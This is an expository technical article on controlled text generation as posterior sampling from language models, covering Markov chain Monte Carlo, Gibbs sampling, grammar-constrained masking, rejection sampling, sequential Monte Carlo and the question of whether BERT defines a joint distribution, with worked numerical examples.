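# Controlled text generation as posterior sampling: Markov chain methods for language models and their safety uses

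## What does it mean to sample text from a posterior?

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a required property, such as a polite reply or a program that compiles. In one approach, taken from Bayesian statistics, researchers treat the language model as a prior belief about which texts are likely and the requirement as evidence, then draw texts from the resulting posterior distribution. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for realistic texts, so researchers often approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that start from some text and repeatedly revise it at random. These methods also have uses in AI safety, such as removing toxic language and estimating how often a model would produce a rare harmful output.

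A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special token that ends the text. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · p(end | x₁ … xₙ)

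Although the model works one token at a time, it defines a probability distribution over all finite texts. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) starts from this definition. The individual probabilities are tiny. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence "There is always a chance" has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. These small values are not a problem, because the methods below only compare one text with another.

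### Asking for a property and conditioning on it

Asking for a polite reply in the prompt changes the probabilities of all the texts that could follow. Polite replies usually become more likely, but impolite ones keep some probability. Xefteri and colleagues found the same problem with sentence structure. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, a syntax tree with blanks for the words, which called for a sentence of the form "There is [adverb] a [noun]". GPT-4 produced "There is clearly a big problem", but the tree has no place for the adjective "big". In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for test files for the SQLite database, with an example in the prompt. Only 2 of 500 outputs obeyed the grammar for such files. Newer models probably do better on requests like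 these, but a prompt still can't guarantee that the output meets a requirement or control exactly how much the requirement counts.

Conditioning works on the probabilities directly. It takes whatever distribution the model and the prompt define and reweights each text by how well that text meets the requirement. Prompting and conditioning combine freely, since, as Xefteri and colleagues note, instructions in the prompt simply become part of the prior. Their own sampler, which approximates the posterior, raised the match between requested and actual sentence structure from 12.31 to 93.69 for the old model GPT2-large and from 35.33 to about 93 for Llama3-8B. (The measure is the F1 score, on which 100 is a perfect match.)

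The reweighting needs a few definitions. The *prior* p(x) is the probability that the unmodified language model gives to a text x. The *constraint* φ(x) is a function, never negative, that scores how well x meets the requirement. Together they define the *posterior*:

π(x) = p(x) φ(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x′) φ(x′) over all texts x′

Z is the *normalising constant*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this field, the posterior is usually the *target distribution*, the distribution a sampler should draw from. Names for φ vary. For example, *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same formula but calls φ a "potential". When φ(x) is the probability that x has the wanted property, the formula is Bayes' rule, and Z is the probability that a text from the unmodified model has that property.

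A constraint is *hard* if it takes only the values 0 and 1. The standard example is a grammar, which a program either obeys or does not. The posterior is then the model's distribution with the invalid texts removed and the relative probabilities of the valid texts unchanged. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) defines φ by setting a threshold on a score of how risky a text looks, so Z is the total probability, under the model, of the texts that pass the threshold. All other constraints are *soft*. One example is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text polite. A score from a model of human preferences can also serve as a soft constraint.

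### Four replies, by hand

Suppose someone asks "Will you come on Sunday?" and the model can produce only four replies.

| Reply | Prior p(x) | Politeness φ(x) | Product p(x)φ(x) | Posterior π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, can't." | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "Sorry, can't." | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.375 |
| "No, but thank you." | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.375 |
| "Sorry, but thank you." | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

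The products add up to Z = 0.48, and dividing each product by 0.48 gives the last column. "No, can't." was the most likely reply under the prior, but it now comes up in only one draw in 24. "Sorry, can't." and "No, but thank you." tie because the first is more likely under the prior and the second is more polite by the same factor. If we instead use a hard constraint, counting replies with a score of at least 0.5 as polite and the rest as impolite, Z is 0.60 and the posterior is 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The three remaining replies keep the 3 : 2 : 1 proportion they had in the prior.

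Much of the literature uses the term *energy*, a word from physics that here means minus the logarithm of an unnormalised probability. Likely texts have low energy. Products of probabilities become sums of energies, which is convenient when several requirements apply at once. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) adds up one energy for fluency, one for the wanted attribute and, for some tasks, others for closeness to an original text, each with a weight that the user picks. With natural logarithms, "No, can't." has energy 0.92 from the prior and 3.00 from the constraint, for a total of 3.91, while "No, but thank you." has a total of 1.71. Changing the weights changes the target distribution. Doubling the weight on politeness squares φ, which raises the posterior probability of "No, but thank you." to 0.44 and lowers that of "Sorry, can't." to 0.29.

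### Why draw a sample at all?

An alternative to sampling is to search for the single text with the highest posterior probability, which may work well for someone who needs a good answer only once. Among the four replies, the search ends in a tie, and it would return whichever reply the tie-break favours every time, even though the other three together hold more than 60 per cent of the posterior. Maximising the politeness score alone is worse, because it always selects "Sorry, but thank you.", the reply that is least probable under the language model.

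Some applications need varied samples. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues have in mind program fuzzing, which looks for bugs by feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. The inputs must be valid, or the program rejects them at once, and they must differ, or they all run the same code.

Samples also support estimates that a single best text cannot. For example, the posterior probability that a polite reply opens with "Sorry" is 0.58, and counting over enough draws would find this value without computing the table. *Gibbs Sampling for the Uninitiated* (Resnik and Hardisty, 2010) makes the general point with a coin that lands heads in 4 of 10 flips. The single best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.4, but 0.3 or 0.5 would explain the flips about four-fifths as well, and keeping only the best estimate discards that information.

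Drawing the sample is the hard part. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens, too many to compute Z term by term. Rejection sampling avoids the sum by drawing texts from the unmodified model and, under a hard constraint, discarding the invalid ones. The remaining texts follow the posterior exactly. But at the rate of 2 valid SQLite files in 500, each valid file takes about 250 draws, and this number grows without limit as the property gets rarer. The model also can't simply write a posterior sample from left to right, because the right probability for the next token depends on text that does not exist yet. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls such a target non-causal.

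### Markov chains

A *Markov chain* is a random sequence in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. For text, a state is usually a complete draft and a step is a revision of it. Resnik and Hardisty describe the aim as a walk through the space of possibilities that visits each point in proportion to its probability. Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, traces the idea to Los Alamos, where Metropolis and colleagues simulated a liquid in equilibrium with its gas in 1953. They realised that they could use any Markov chain with the same equilibrium distribution instead of imitating the real motion of the molecules.

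That equilibrium is the chain's *stationary distribution*, meaning that if the current text follows it, the next text does too. For a finite set of texts, a chain has only one stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting text if two mild conditions hold. The chain must be able to get from every text to every other, perhaps in many steps, and it must not cycle through groups of texts in a fixed order.

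To build a chain with a chosen stationary distribution π, designers usually aim for a stronger property, *detailed balance*. Write P(x → y) for the probability that a chain at x moves to y in one step. Detailed balance requires, for every pair of texts,

π(x) P(x → y) = π(y) P(y → x)

Suppose a very large number of copies of the chain are spread over the texts in proportion to π. Detailed balance means that in each step, as many copies move from text x to text y as from y to x. No text gains or loses copies overall, so the proportions stay the same.

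In 1970 Hastings generalised the 1953 scheme into the *Metropolis-Hastings* method, which turns almost any way of suggesting revisions into a chain with this property. The method needs a *proposal*, a rule q(y | x) that gives the probability of suggesting y when the current text is x. Each step runs as follows.

1. Draw a suggestion y from q(y | x).
2. Compute the ratio r = π(y) q(x | y) / (π(x) q(y | x)).
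3. Move to y with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at x, and count x once more.

The ratio contains π, and π contains the intractable Z. But Z appears above and below the line:

π(y) / π(x) = [p(y)φ(y)/Z] / [p(x)φ(x)/Z] = p(y)φ(y) / (p(x)φ(x))

It cancels, and the sampler needs only the prior and the constraint at two texts, both of which a computer can evaluate.

A symmetric proposal could suggest each of the other three replies with probability 1/3. The q terms then cancel as well. A suggested move from "No, but thank you." to "No, can't." has r = 0.02/0.18, so the sampler accepts it with probability about 0.11. The reverse move has r = 9, so the sampler always accepts it. Detailed balance holds for this pair because 0.375 × 1/3 × 0.11 and 0.0417 × 1/3 × 1 are both about 0.014.

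Geyer gives the general proof. Suppose r ≤ 1 for the move from x to y. The flow from x to y is π(x) q(y | x) r, which equals π(y) q(x | y) by the definition of r. The ratio for the return move is 1/r, which is at least 1, so the sampler always accepts that move, and the flow back is also π(y) q(x | y).

The q terms matter when the proposal suggests some replies more often than others. Suppose the sampler draws each suggestion from the language model, so that q(y | x) = p(y). The prior then cancels out of r, leaving φ(y)/φ(x), and the sampler accepts the move from "No, but thank you." to "No, can't." with probability 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. This probability is lower than before because the new proposal suggests "No, can't." 40 per cent of the time instead of a third.

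Geyer warns against repeating step 1 until the sampler accepts a proposal, as in rejection sampling, and recording only the accepted texts. This breaks the guarantee, because likely texts appear as often as they should only if the current text is counted again each time a move is rejected. Proposing an impossible text is harmless. If φ(y) = 0, then r = 0 and the chain stays at its current text, provided that it started from a text with positive probability.

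### Gibbs sampling

*Gibbs sampling* redraws each part of the state in turn from its conditional distribution given the newest values of all the other parts. Geman and Geman introduced it under that name in 1984. According to Geyer, they apparently didn't know about the earlier work.

Each of the four replies has two parts, an opening ("No" or "Sorry") and an ending ("can't" or "but thank you"). Suppose we start at "No, but thank you." and redraw the ending while keeping the opening "No". The two possible replies have products 0.02 and 0.18, so the new ending is "can't" with probability 0.02/0.20 = 0.10 and "but thank you" with probability 0.90. If the ending remains "but thank you", redrawing the opening gives "No" with probability 0.18/0.28, about 0.64, and "Sorry" with probability 0.36. Each sum covers only the alternatives for one part. For a real draft, that means one term for each token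 in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of scoring but far less than summing over all 10⁹⁴ texts.

Gibbs sampling has no step for accepting or rejecting, yet it is a case of Metropolis-Hastings. Split the text into the part u that changes and the part v that stays. The proposal for a new part u* is π(u* | v), and the ratio becomes

r = π(u*, v) π(u | v) / (π(u, v) π(u* | v)) = π(v) / π(v) = 1

since π(u, v) = π(u | v) π(v). Every proposal passes. In numbers, the move from "No, but thank you." to "No, can't." has the ratio (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.18 × 0.10), which is 1. The price is that the sampler must know the exact conditional distribution of the part it redraws. Repeating the update on the same part also gains nothing, so a Gibbs sampler has to keep moving through the text.

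### How long must a chain run?

The guarantees describe the long run, but real chains run for a finite number of steps. The *mixing time* is the number of steps a chain needs to come close to its stationary distribution from any start. With the symmetric proposal, the chain on the four replies needs only two steps from any reply to bring all four probabilities within one percentage point of the posterior. For real texts, the mixing time is usually unknown.

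*Burn-in* means discarding the early steps, which still reflect the starting text. Geyer considers it harmless but unnecessary, since any text you wouldn't mind having in the sample is a good place to start.

Successive states are also *correlated*, because each is a revision of the one before, so they provide less information than the same number of independent draws. In Geyer's numerical example, each value is 0.99 times the previous one plus noise, and ten thousand draws provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

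A worse failure cannot be detected from the output. Suppose a hard constraint allows only "No, can't." and "Sorry, but thank you." These differ in both parts, so a Gibbs sampler that changes one part at a time would have to pass through a forbidden reply, and it stays at its starting text forever. If the two replies in between had a very small probability instead of none, the chain would eventually cross, perhaps after millions of steps, but until then it would look settled. Geyer calls this *pseudo-convergence* and notes that some of the most alarming cases occur in discrete spaces, which include text. Comparing several chains from different starts helps only if at least one begins in each isolated region, and a user who does not know the regions cannot ensure that. Geyer advises running the chain overnight at the very least.

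## Can the posterior be sampled one token at a time?

A language model generates text from left to right, and in principle a sampler can draw from the posterior the same way. Besides the model's own probability for each candidate token, the sampler needs the probability that the model, continuing from that token, will finish with a text that meets the constraint. With these probabilities, it could draw exact, independent samples in a single pass, without a Markov chain.

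To derive the rule, let s be the text so far. Let c(s) be the average of φ(x) over all the complete texts x that the model might write after starting with s. Under a hard constraint, c(s) is the probability that the finished text will be valid. The texts that begin with s have total probability p(s) under the model, so their products p(x)φ(x) add up to p(s)c(s), and they hold a share p(s)c(s)/Z of the posterior. The texts that begin with s followed by the token y hold a share p(sy)c(sy)/Z. Dividing this by the share of s gives the posterior probability of y as the next token:

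π(y | s) = p(y | s) · c(sy) / c(s)

Since c(s) is the same for every y, the sampler only has to multiply the model's probability for each token y by c(sy) and rescale the results to sum to 1.

The four replies to the Sunday invitation confirm this. Under the prior, 40 per cent of replies open with "Sorry" and 60 per cent with "No". The average politeness of the endings is 0.7 after "Sorry" and one third after "No". Multiplying each opening's prior probability by its average politeness gives 0.28 and 0.20, so the posterior probability of "Sorry" is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58, which matches the full table.

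The quantity c has several names. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, who use it for grammars, call it expected future grammaticality. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls it future validity. The most general name, expected future potential, also covers soft constraints and comes from *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025).

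### Masking forbidden tokens

Most software for structured output leaves c out. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual procedure. After each token, a parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The sampler sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and draws the next token. This requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, which commercial services such as OpenAI's did not offer at the time.

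Masking keeps the text within the grammar, but it replaces c with 1 for every allowed token, however unlikely a valid ending is after that token. Suppose a model's first token is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. After 0 the model reaches a valid ending with probability 0.1, and after 1 it always does.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share in the posterior | Share under masking |
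|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The grammar allows both first tokens, so 90 per cent of texts sampled with masking start with 0. After a 0, masking blocks the invalid endings, which raises the probability of a valid one from 0.1 to 1. Under the posterior, only 0.09/0.19 of texts, about 47 per cent, start with 0.

Masking produces a valid text x with probability p(x) divided by L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ, where Lₜ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at step t. This most favors texts that passed through a step where the model gave most of its probability to forbidden tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no word may have more than five characters. Masking can lead the model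 to "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every token so far is allowed, but the obvious continuation is forbidden and all others are improbable.

The distortion occurs even when the model has no preference among strings. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the model gives all strings the same probability and 17 of them obey the grammar, so each of those 17 should have probability 1/17. Masking still favours some of them because it divides the probability evenly among the allowed tokens at each step, even if one token leads to many valid strings and another to few.

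Nie and colleagues prove that masking is exact at a given step only if c is the same for all the allowed tokens. They also measured the error by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For strings of balanced brackets of length 16, nested at most three deep, the distance between masking and the posterior was 0.996 with the open model Qwen3-8B. This case is extreme because the unmasked model would write such a string only about once in ten million tries. For small sets of valid records in JSON, a common data format, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them, does not help because it reproduces the distribution it is given, which here is the masked one.

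Whether the distortion matters depends on what the samples are for. Loula and colleagues corrected it in several practical tasks and found modest gains. Accuracy in writing database queries rose from 0.559 to 0.597, and accuracy in stating planning goals did not change significantly. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constrained decoding helps small models more than large ones, if the constraint fits the language the user wants. Someone who needs one valid query can therefore use masking and skip the Markov chain. But drawing more masked samples won't correct the bias if the frequencies need to be right. In the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that the distance between the masked samples and the posterior stayed the same however many samples they took.

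### Why the missing factor is hard to compute

The direct way to compute c is to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers the chance that a text of fixed length will end in the word "love". If the model chose every token independently, this would just be the probability of "love" at the last position. But in an autoregressive model, the last word depends on everything before it, so the sum runs over practically every possible text.

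*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that, given a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method can avoid the sum in general. In the paper's construction, a valid text is a logical formula followed by a list of true and false values, written as 1s and 0s, that makes the formula true. A valid text of n symbols has weight (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹, the probability it would have under a model that chooses between 0, 1 and stopping with equal probability at every step. The example therefore combines a very simple prior with a hard constraint.

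Scoring a finished text is easy, since a computer only has to insert the values and check the formula. Choosing the first value can be hard. For any formula F, the text can begin with the formula "A is false, or F is true", where A is a new variable whose value comes first. This longer formula always has a solution with A = 0, but it has one with A = 1 only if some values make F true. A sampler that could determine whether the next token can be 1 could therefore determine whether F has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for this problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

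Lin and colleagues conclude that no standard autoregressive model can represent this distribution for texts of every length unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length. More training data does not remove this limit, and neither does accepting an approximation, because getting the next-token probabilities right to within a constant factor is also intractable. The theorem does not rule out models that write intermediate text before answering, an approach that has become common since 2021. Such models can represent more distributions than models that answer directly.

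The difficulty can also come from the model, even when the constraint is simple. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) describe a model that writes m random bits and treats them as values for a formula's variables. If the bits make the formula true, the text ends there, and otherwise the model adds one more symbol before stopping. The constraint requires only that the text end right after the m bits. Z is the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it means counting the solutions, which computer scientists consider even harder than finding one. Pachet and Roy connect this with a familiar failure, where a model asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables misses by one.

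These theorems all concern the worst case. For a particular prompt and constraint, a sampler can estimate c by having the model finish the text many times from each candidate token and counting the valid results. This works better when c is larger. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the truth, the total variation error in the next token is at most δ/(c̄ − δ), where c̄ is the average of c over the allowed tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities. With δ = 0.01 and c̄ = 0.5, the error is at most about 2 per cent. With c̄ = 0.02, the bound is 100 per cent, which is the largest error possible.

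Another option is to learn c from failures. ASAp, an algorithm by Park and colleagues, initially treats every allowed prefix as leading to a valid text, and lowers its estimates whenever a sample runs into a dead end. It converges in the limit but may need thousands of samples to get close. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that in the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the posterior than samples from plain masking.

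### Drawing whole texts and discarding the failures

Rejection sampling doesn't need c. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so a valid text takes 1/Z attempts on average. In the example with 0 and 1, Z is 0.19 and the average is 5.3 attempts, compared with about 250 for the SQLite files. With a soft constraint φ that is never greater than 1, the sampler accepts a text x with probability φ(x), so one of the four replies takes about two attempts.

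Lipkin and colleagues relate the expected number of samples that rejection sampling needs to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Under a hard constraint, the posterior probability of a valid text is its prior probability divided by Z, the probability that a text drawn from the model satisfies the constraint. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is therefore log(1/Z), and the expected number of samples is its exponential, 1/Z. Rejection sampling works well when the constraint changes the model's behaviour only a little, but becomes impractical when the change is large.

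If the model meets the constraint once in ten attempts, rejection sampling is the better choice. Ten attempts give one exact sample on average, and the next sample is independent of it. Ten steps of a Markov chain guarantee neither exactness nor independence. A more explicit prompt may raise Z, but it also changes the prior and therefore the posterior.

Lipkin and colleagues apply the same idea to single tokens. Their sampler draws a token, checks it and, if the constraint forbids it, removes it from the candidates and draws again. The result has the same distribution as masking, but the sampler usually checks far fewer tokens than the full vocabulary, which may exceed 100,000. This makes it practical to use checks that are too slow to run on every token. The sampler still has the bias of masking, which needs a separate correction.

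### Estimating the chance of success

A classifier can approximate c. The best-known method of this kind is FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021), which trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the complete text will have the wanted property, then multiplies the classifier's output by the language model's next-token probabilities. If the classifier were perfect, this would be the exact rule. In practice the classifier makes errors, and no later step corrects them. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* recounts an earlier study that combined FUDGE with fine-tuning to make Llama-3.1-8B use particular English constructions. The combination succeeded 87 per cent of the time with one construction and 50 per cent with six.

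Estimates that take less computation come from the grammar itself. Nie and colleagues looked one step ahead, adding up the probabilities of the tokens that the grammar would allow after each candidate. In a bracket test, this reduced the distance from the posterior to 0.359, compared with 0.418 for masking, and slowed the model by less than 1 per cent. On some JSON formats, it made the results worse. Classifiers and short lookaheads make most sense for properties that show early and need not hold exactly, such as a formal tone. For these properties, one pass with a rough c may be good enough, and it takes much less computation than many revisions.

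For some constraints, we can compute c exactly if we replace the language model with a simpler one. A *hidden Markov model* generates text by moving at random between a fixed number of hidden states and writing one token from each. Its current hidden state contains everything about the past that matters for future tokens. Language models lack this bounded memory, which Pachet and Roy identify as the condition for exact calculation. GeLaTo (2023) and Ctrl-G (2024) train a hidden Markov model on text from the language model and use it to compute c. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) builds on both systems.

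The constraint has to be a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time and accepts or rejects the text at the end. For example, requiring the word "winter" takes only two states, "not seen yet" and "seen", if the word is a single token. The calculation then runs backwards.

1. At the last position, give each pair of a hidden state and an automaton state the value 1 if the automaton accepts there and 0 if it does not.
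2. One position earlier, set the value of each pair to the average of the values it can lead to, weighted by the hidden Markov model's probabilities for the next state and token.
3. Continue to the beginning of the text.

As the language model generates text, the system estimates the current hidden state from the text so far, looks up the values and multiplies each next-token probability by the resulting c. Every output meets the constraint because c is 0 wherever a valid ending is impossible. The accuracy of the output frequencies depends on how accurate the hidden Markov model's predictions are.

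Some rules need very large automata. If each token must lead to a single next state, the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. A nondeterministic automaton, which allows several next states, stays small, but one text can then follow several paths, and a simple sum would count it once for each. Sun and Meel work backwards, collecting random samples of valid endings and counting each ending on only one path. Their estimate of c is, with a chosen probability, within a chosen percentage of the hidden Markov model's true value, and the running time is polynomial. As they point out, MCMC and SMC methods generally have no such guarantee. For required keywords, exact lengths and similar patterns, methods based on the hidden Markov model are therefore preferable to a chain of unknown mixing time, as long as the user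 accepts the simpler model's predictions of how the text will continue.

Automata also work with diffusion language models, which start from a blank text and fill in many positions at each step. The model predicts these positions independently, so parts that are fine on their own may not fit together. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but choosing the characters separately can produce "..". Because each prediction within a step doesn't depend on the tokens chosen at other positions, a backward calculation over the automaton gives exact samples at that step. On a benchmark of function calls, this raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 22.3 to 69.0 per cent when it sampled, and from 63.9 to 71.5 per cent when it always took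 the most likely option, while adding less than 5 per cent to the running time. Although each step is exact, the process as a whole still doesn't sample from the posterior, much as with masking.

When there are few valid texts, neither approximation nor a Markov chain is needed. Nie and colleagues computed c exactly for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, and the distance from the posterior fell to zero within numerical precision.

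### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) does not need an accurate c. It extends many partial texts in parallel and shifts computation towards the more promising ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed it as a general way to steer language models, and Loula and colleagues developed it for code and other formal languages.

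Masked decoding produces a valid text x with probability p(x)/(L₁ · … · Lₙ), while the posterior probability is p(x)/Z. Weighting each text by L₁ · … · Lₙ corrects for the difference, and Z cancels when the weights are rescaled. SMC updates this weight as it generates the text. It begins with N empty texts, called particles, each with weight 1, and repeats three steps until all are complete.

1. Extend each particle by one token, using masked decoding.
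2. Multiply its weight by L, the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step.
3. Resample. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then give all of them the average weight.

In the example with 0 and 1, about 90 of 100 particles start with 0 and 10 start with 1. The grammar allows both tokens, so L is 1 and all the weights stay at 1. At the next step, L is 0.1 after a 0 and 1.0 after a 1. The particles that start with 0 then have a total weight of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and those that start with 1 have a total weight of 10 × 1.0 = 10. Each resampled particle therefore starts with 0 with probability 9/19, or about 47 per cent, which matches the posterior. The average weight before resampling, 19/100, is an estimate of Z.

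Resampling itself adds some randomness, so Loula and colleagues do it only when the weights have become very unequal. They compute (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted particles that would be equivalent to the current set, and resample if it falls below a threshold such as a third of N. In the example it is 33.1, just below the threshold.

The result is correct for large N. With only ten particles, the chance that none of them starts with 1 is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and resampling can't bring back a beginning that no particle has. A text drawn from the ten weighted particles therefore starts with 0 about 60 per cent of the time, which is much closer to the correct 47 per cent than masking's 90 per cent, but still too high. Loula and colleagues note that the number of particles needed for weighting without resampling grows exponentially with the divergence between the posterior and the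 distribution that produces the texts. Resampling along the way often greatly reduces that number.

SMC can also use checks that require too much computation for masking, such as running an unfinished program. Whenever the score of a partial text changes, the sampler multiplies the weight by the new score divided by the old one. Over a whole text, the intermediate scores cancel and only the final score remains. A poor intermediate score therefore wastes particles but does not change the distribution that SMC approaches as N grows, unless that score is zero for a text that could still succeed. FUDGE does not correct for poor intermediate scores in this way. The same cancellation lets researchers guide the sampler with trained networks, called learned twist functions.

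Computing the weights requires L, which the token-by-token rejection sampler never computes because it does not check the whole vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues show that an estimate is enough if it is right on average. In their simplest version, the sampler draws until it has found two valid tokens. It uses the first and estimates L as 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of forbidden tokens it drew before finding the second.

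Loula and colleagues compared sampling with ten particles to running the same Llama models, of 8 or 70 billion parameters, without constraints. The average score rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in stating planning goals, from 0.13 to 0.58 in designing drug-like molecules, from 0.21 to 0.41 in Python data science and from 0.53 to 0.62 in database queries. Much of the gain came from the slower checks, which gave the sampler information that the model alone did not have. In the planning task the check simulated the plan, and in the Python task it ran the program on a test case. The weights mattered too, and methods whose output was closer to the posterior tended to score higher.

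*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* tests a constraint that masking handles badly. A tutoring program has to use a certain construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing, somewhere in its reply. Almost any next token is compatible with that, so a mask forbids little until the reply is about to end. The paper uses a quick check that rewards a partial reply for containing "enjoy" and a strict one that parses the finished sentence. With both checks, a model of only 0.5 billion parameters produced the required constructions 98 per cent of the time, up from 58 per cent. Another language model graded the texts, and human raters broadly agreed with it on a sample of 99. Each reply was the particle with the highest weight, so the result shows that SMC finds valid texts but not that their frequencies match the posterior.

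SMC is preferable to a Markov chain when a text can be judged before it is complete. Code is a good example, because a misspelt column name or a crash on line three can be detected long before the program is finished. SMC is a poor choice when only the complete text can be judged, as with a story whose last sentence has to reverse the meaning of the first. The weights then stay equal until the end, when resampling can only copy whole texts, not improve them. An SMC sampler that cannot backtrack is also unable to change an early token that every surviving particle shares. A Markov chain works on complete drafts and can change any part of them, including the first word. It can also correct the bias of masked decoding, as Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues do by using that method to propose each revision.

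## What does Gibbs sampling from a masked language model converge to, and how fast?

A Gibbs sampler needs the exact conditional distribution of each token given all the others. A left-to-right model does not provide this directly, but a masked language model seems to. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so one run of the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at a hidden position.

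Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, turned this into a text generator.

1. Start with a text of the chosen length, for example one in which every position is hidden.
2. Pick a position at random and hide its token.
3. Draw a new token from BERT's prediction for that position.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat many times.

If unconstrained Gibbs sampling works, it draws from BERT's prior p(x), to which users could then add constraints.

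Wang and Cho generated 1,000 texts of 40 tokens each with BERT and with GPT, OpenAI's left-to-right model of 2018. Human judges rated the fluency of 100 texts per model on a four-point scale. GPT averaged 2.80, the smaller version of BERT 2.65 and the larger one 2.37. BERT's texts were far more varied, scoring about 10 on a measure of overlap between the texts in a sample, where 100 means they are identical. GPT's scored 40. To get coherent text, Wang and Cho drew only from the 100 most probable tokens at each step. They also advised running several chains, because a single chain tends to get stuck.

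### The claim that BERT defines a distribution over texts

Wang and Cho argued that BERT is a Markov random field, a model that scores each text with a product of factors and divides by a normalising constant:

P(x) = s₁(x) · s₂(x) · … · sₙ(x) / Z

The factor sₜ(x) is the exponential of the raw score that BERT gives to the token at position t when that position is hidden. "BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak" then derives that the conditional distribution of one token under P is BERT's prediction for it. If so, the procedure would be true Gibbs sampling, with P as its stationary distribution.

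The derivation contains a mistake, which Cho explained and took responsibility for in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF*. Changing the token at position t changes all the factors, not only sₜ, because BERT reads that token when it predicts the other positions. The derivation treated the other factors as constants and cancelled them. A correct Gibbs step would have to recompute them for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. For a text of 20 tokens, that means more than half a million runs of the network to redraw one token.

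Cho added that BERT's predictions are still conditional distributions, but that there may be no joint distribution from which they come.

### Predictions that contradict each other

*Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives a two-token example of how this can happen. Each token is either a or b. Given the second token, the first is the same letter with probability 0.99. Given the first token, the second is a or b with probability 0.5 each. Each conditional is a valid distribution, but no joint distribution has both, because if the first token depends on the second, the second must also depend on the first. Statisticians call such conditionals *incompatible*.

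Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, use a *rectangle test* to detect incompatibility in real models. Take a text with the token A at one position and B at another, and replace them with A′ and B′. One route changes A first and the other changes B first. Each step has a ratio, the model's probability for the new token divided by its probability for the old one. If the model's predictions came from one joint distribution, the ratios along either route would multiply to the probability of the final text divided by that of the original. The test takes logarithms and subtracts one route from the other:

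δ = [log p(A′ | B)/p(A | B) + log p(B′ | A′)/p(B | A′)] − [log p(B′ | A)/p(B | A) + log p(A′ | B′)/p(A | B′)]

Every term is also conditioned on the rest of the text, which stays fixed. If δ is not 0, no joint distribution has these conditionals.

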